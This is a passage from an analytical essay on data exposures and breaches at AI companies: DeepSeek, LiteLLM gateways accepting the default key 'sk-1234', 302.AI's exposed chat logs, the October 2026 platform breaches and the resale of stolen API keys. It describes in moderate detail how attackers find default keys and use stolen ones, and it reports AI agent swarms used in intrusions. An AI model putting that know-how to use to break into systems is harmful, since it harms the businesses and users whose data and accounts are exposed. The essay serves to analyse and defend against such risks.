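Nextcloud is a better comparison. It is a German file-storage software company whose main business is not AI. According to teiss' *Nextcloud exposes 367,000 internal records in unprotected database*, researchers found an unprotected Nextcloud database on 18 May 2026. It ran on Elasticsearch and held employee information, client contracts, invoices and scripts for installing Nextcloud's software on customers' systems. TechRadar's *Nextcloud leaks 367K records* reported in July that Nextcloud blamed a hosting misconfiguration and said customers' servers were unaffected. Nextcloud closed the database within two days of being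 warned, whereas DeepSeek apparently closed its own in less than an hour.

These cases show that a company doesn't need to be young, or to work on AI, to leave data open. Wiz could still be right, because fast growth could make such mistakes more common. Testing that would require comparing how often different kinds of companies make them.

### What wider measurements show

Wiz's most useful figures concern LiteLLM, an open-source "AI gateway" that companies put between their own software and the AI models they pay for. The gateway can hold an API key for every model provider. Anyone with the master key controls the gateway and can read those keys. LiteLLM's setup guide gives "sk-1234" as an example master key, with an instruction to replace it.

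In February 2026 Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that outsiders could reach. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reported in September that 294 of them, or 9.6%, accepted the example key from the guide. Of these, 191 had no master key set, so any value would have worked. The other 103 still used the example key.

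In older versions of LiteLLM, a gateway without a master key gave every visitor administrator rights. DeepSeek's database was probably exposed in a similar way, because ClickHouse's default account admitted anyone who could reach it. LiteLLM's security policy treats a missing master key as the operator's mistake, not a vulnerability. Attackers look for such mistakes. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests from 73 internet addresses to LiteLLM's administrative pages, including attempts to guess sk-1234 and similar keys.

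The 9.6% applies only to gateways reachable from the internet. Operators who kept theirs on private networks were probably more careful, and Wiz could not count them. Some of the 3,074 may also have been honeypots. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but it believed most were decoys or test systems, so nobody has a reliable current figure.

The operators were not necessarily AI companies either. Wiz estimated that roughly a third of cloud environments contained LiteLLM, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. Many of those environments must belong to ordinary businesses that use AI models. The scan is good evidence that people install AI tools carelessly, but it doesn't help much in judging whether fast-growing AI services are less secure than other companies.

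The exposure at 302.AI in October 2026 involved an AI aggregator, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers, including DeepSeek. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone could open one of its storage areas on Azure. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the storage area held 17.6 million files, and that images, video and audio made up most of the volume. More than 144,000 files were chat logs that recorded prompts, answers and the model used. Some included home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed in themselves.

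302.AI took the data offline after the researchers contacted the company, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied it. The model developers had not been breached, but a user who trusted one of them could still have had a private conversation exposed, because the aggregator held a copy.

A closer parallel to DeepSeek came a year earlier, when Cybernews found an unprotected Elasticsearch database at Vyro AI. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) noted that Vyro's apps had more than 150 million downloads, although its writer had never heard of the company.

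More cases like this one would not be enough to show that AI companies are unusually careless, because researchers choose where to look. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it had suddenly become famous, and a leak at an AI company attracts more readers than one at a company in a less prominent industry. The number of reported cases would rise with public interest in AI even if AI companies were no worse at security than other companies.

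*Keys on Doormats*, by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), avoids much of this problem by covering about 10 million popular websites. They searched the sites' landing pages for API keys and tested whether the keys worked. They found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, spread over 9,804 sites. One belonged to a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and another to a national energy provider. The keys had been public for 12 months on average.

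Demir and colleagues also emailed warnings to the owners, but 58% of the emails bounced, which suggests that DeepSeek's missing security contact was fairly typical. Two weeks after the warnings, the number of exposures had fallen by half but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, apparently because many owners had taken a key off the page without cancelling it.

Neither the LiteLLM scan nor the 302.AI investigation had a comparison group outside AI. Demir and colleagues included every sector, but they did not calculate separate rates for AI companies and others. A fair test would scan all the public systems of AI companies and other software companies of similar age and size in the same way, then compare how many in each group had left a database open. Without such a test, Wiz's claim about growth is a reasonable guess.

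Another experiment shows that outsiders do obtain material from AI services. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, a security company, sent widely used services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties later visited the addresses and tried the credentials. Dragos blamed compromised providers and poor data handling, among other causes. Nobody has similar evidence that outsiders accessed DeepSeek's database, apart from Wiz's own visit. However, Dragos tested only AI services, so its results can't be used to compare their security with that of email providers or online shops.

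### Ordinary weaknesses and AI attackers

In January 2025 it made sense to contrast "futuristic threats" with basic risks. Wiz had opened DeepSeek's database with a web browser and one short command, without advanced AI. By October 2026, futuristic threats and basic risks had become much harder to separate.

That month attackers broke into a series of AI developer platforms, which run models or host software for programmers. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, a post for Wiz, counted at least nine that had disclosed incidents, and three more reports followed in early November. In these incidents attackers stole credentials or exploited weaknesses to get in, whereas DeepSeek's database could be reached without a break-in.

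Several companies reported signs of an "agent swarm", many AI programs working on parts of an attack at the same time. The table gives Read and McCarthy's summary of what six of the victims had said by the end of October.

| Company | Reported way in | Reported signs of an agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Credentials | Yes |
| Zeabur | Credentials | None listed |
| Lightning AI | Credentials | None listed |
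| OpenCode | A "legacy system" | Yes |
| Warp | An outside vendor | Yes |
| Railway | Build infrastructure | None listed |

The evidence for the swarms was thin, since most of the companies had not yet published technical details. Fireworks later hired Unit 42 to investigate, and the investigators attributed the 6 October attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). That is compatible with a swarm, because criminals can direct AI agents.

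Victim counts can also easily be too high. 蕃新聞's *10月資安事件接連曝光 AI金鑰與軟體供應鏈成攻擊焦點* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, warned that lists of hacked organisations on social media mixed intrusions with routine repairs. For example, the programming language PHP appeared on such lists, although its developers had only announced security updates.

Other incidents make the reports of AI-run attacks more believable. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, attributed an intrusion at the company to an autonomous system of AI agents (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). In September The Hacker News described a criminal who had used several agents together (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reported on another campaign, which lasted ten days and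 averaged about 1,900 servers a day.

Wiz was right that basic mistakes would keep doing great damage. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces an October attack on LiteLLM to a master key that its developers had accidentally put in a public code repository and never fully cancelled. The attackers used the key to break in, stole a token for the code-hosting site GitHub, and published a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. The company could have prevented the attack with the kind of routine work that DeepSeek neglected.

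But a security team that set its priorities by Wiz's contrast would have been badly prepared. If AI agents can search thousands of servers in a day, they will probably find a forgotten database sooner. Some intrusions also exploit flaws that no routine check would catch. The attackers who breached Railway used a "zero-day", a flaw with no fix yet, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

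Wiz never explained which threats it considered futuristic. If it meant AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, the October attacks don't test the claim, because the attackers were apparently people seeking money or access to models.

### The trade in stolen AI keys

The October attackers searched in particular for environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Developers often store API keys there. A thief can use a stolen key to run expensive models while the owner pays, a practice known as LLMjacking, or sell the access through a broker. OpenCode and another victim, CommandCode, thought their attackers wanted to use the models' answers to train a rival model, which is called distillation.

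Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys that belonged to businesses. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of its reported theft. The test was a single request to an AI model, part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently from an automatic check that it still worked.

The thief began using one of the keys heavily four days after the first test. Over the next 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests, or roughly seven a second, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. About 90% succeeded. The requests stopped when somebody dealt with the stolen key. If the owner had cancelled the key during those first four days, the thief would have got almost nothing from it.

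Railway estimated that keys stolen from its customers were used for about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar. At OpenCode, intruders may have obtained keys belonging to 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

The keys in DeepSeek's logs were probably worth less, because DeepSeek's models were cheap and its chatbot was free, so there was less reason to steal access. But anyone who had copied the keys could have tested them within half an hour, as the October thieves did, so even a quick lockdown might have come too late.

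### Whether AI companies need cloud providers' standards

Wiz did not name a particular security standard for AI companies to adopt. DeepSeek's mistake doesn't show that they need an especially demanding one, because any company should put a password on a database full of private messages. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, is also an awkward model for them, because its own researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data.

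Wiz could reply that good standards limit the damage from mistakes. Microsoft's statement that no customer data was involved partly supports this, if the company had deliberately kept that data apart from its researchers' files.

The October attacks provide a stronger argument for strict standards than the DeepSeek case did. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and the workspace company Notion said the breaches there affected some of its own customers. Railway estimated that intruders might have obtained settings from as many as 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total, according to 蕃新聞. Zeabur decided to shut down because of its incident. "Critical" is a fair description of companies like these because one break-in can give an intruder access to thousands of other businesses.

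It would be more sensible to base security standards on what a company stores than on whether it works on AI. A small service that stores its customers' keys needs tight control over who can use them, regular outside testing and a quick way to cancel them all. An AI company that stores neither keys nor conversations could manage with much less.

### Shared DeepSeek chats in Google results

In July 2026, conversations that DeepSeek users had shared appeared in Google's search results. Strangers could again read people's chats, as in January 2025, but the chats were exposed in a different way.

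When a chatbot user presses "share", the service typically creates a web page with a long address that is hard to guess, so that anyone who has the address can open the page without a password. If the address appears somewhere public, a search engine can find the page and list it, unless the service has marked the page with an instruction telling search engines to leave it out. Unlike the people whose messages ended up in log_stream, who had not chosen to publish anything, these users had chosen to create the pages, though many probably expected only a few friends or colleagues to read them.

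Anthropic had the same problem with its chatbot, Claude, that month. Reddit users showed how to find shared chats, and at least 200 appeared in Google's results, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*. Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, put the number in the thousands and wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Grok had already had the same problem.

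The episode suggests that DeepSeek had not done enough to keep shared pages out of search engines, even though other companies' troubles had made the risk well known. It is not evidence of whether DeepSeek now puts passwords on its databases, restricts its ports or removes keys from its logs, because a company could do all of that well and still forget to mark its shared pages as off limits to search engines. Several competitors made the same mistake, so the episode does not set DeepSeek apart from them. A new scan of DeepSeek's public systems, like the one Wiz made in 2025, would be much better evidence of whether its practice has improved.

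### What depends on Wiz's word

Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits when companies worry about open databases, and its post about DeepSeek ended with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Since March 2026 it has belonged to Google, which runs a large cloud business and develops the Gemini models that compete with DeepSeek's. The purchase came more than a year after the DeepSeek post, so Google's ownership matters more for the LiteLLM and October 2026 research. For instance, the large number of stolen requests that Read and McCarthy described went through a service run by Amazon, one of Google's main rivals in cloud computing.

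Wiz's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, and outsiders can check some of them. Microsoft published its own report on the 38-terabyte exposure, and the October victims announced their own incidents. Anyone can see the example key in LiteLLM's setup guide. Another researcher could repeat the Shodan search, although the gateways have changed since February.

The contents of DeepSeek's database are much harder to verify, because only DeepSeek, or another visitor who kept a copy, could confirm Wiz's account. The figures on stolen keys also come from Wiz, which did not name the businesses that owned the keys. Amazon and those businesses could presumably confirm the 30 minutes and the 800,000 requests from their own records. Even if the figures are right, Wiz chose the two cases as examples, so a typical stolen key may go unused for longer or be used for far fewer requests.
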